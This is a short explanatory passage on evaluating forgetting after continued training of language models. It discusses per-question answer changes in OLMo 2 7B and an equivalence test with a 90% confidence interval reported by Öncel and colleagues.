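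Comparing answers question by question can reveal changes that an average hides. After OLMo 2 7B was trained on recent pages, 26.0% of its answers to true-or-false questions about older news changed from wrong to right, and 9.3% changed from right to wrong. Some of the 9.3% must be chance, because a model that is guessing will change its answers in both directions, but Öncel and colleagues treat the figure as real forgetting. Repeat runs with different seeds would show how many answers change for reasons unrelated to the data.

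A small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real drop, so a claim that nothing was lost needs its own statistical test. Öncel and colleagues set a margin of one point in either direction and calculated a 90% confidence interval for the average change across their six models. The interval ran from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 0.7, which is within the margin. This supports the claim for the average, but individual models or benchmarks can still fall outside the margin. OLMo 2, for example, lost up to 6 points on one test of common sense.
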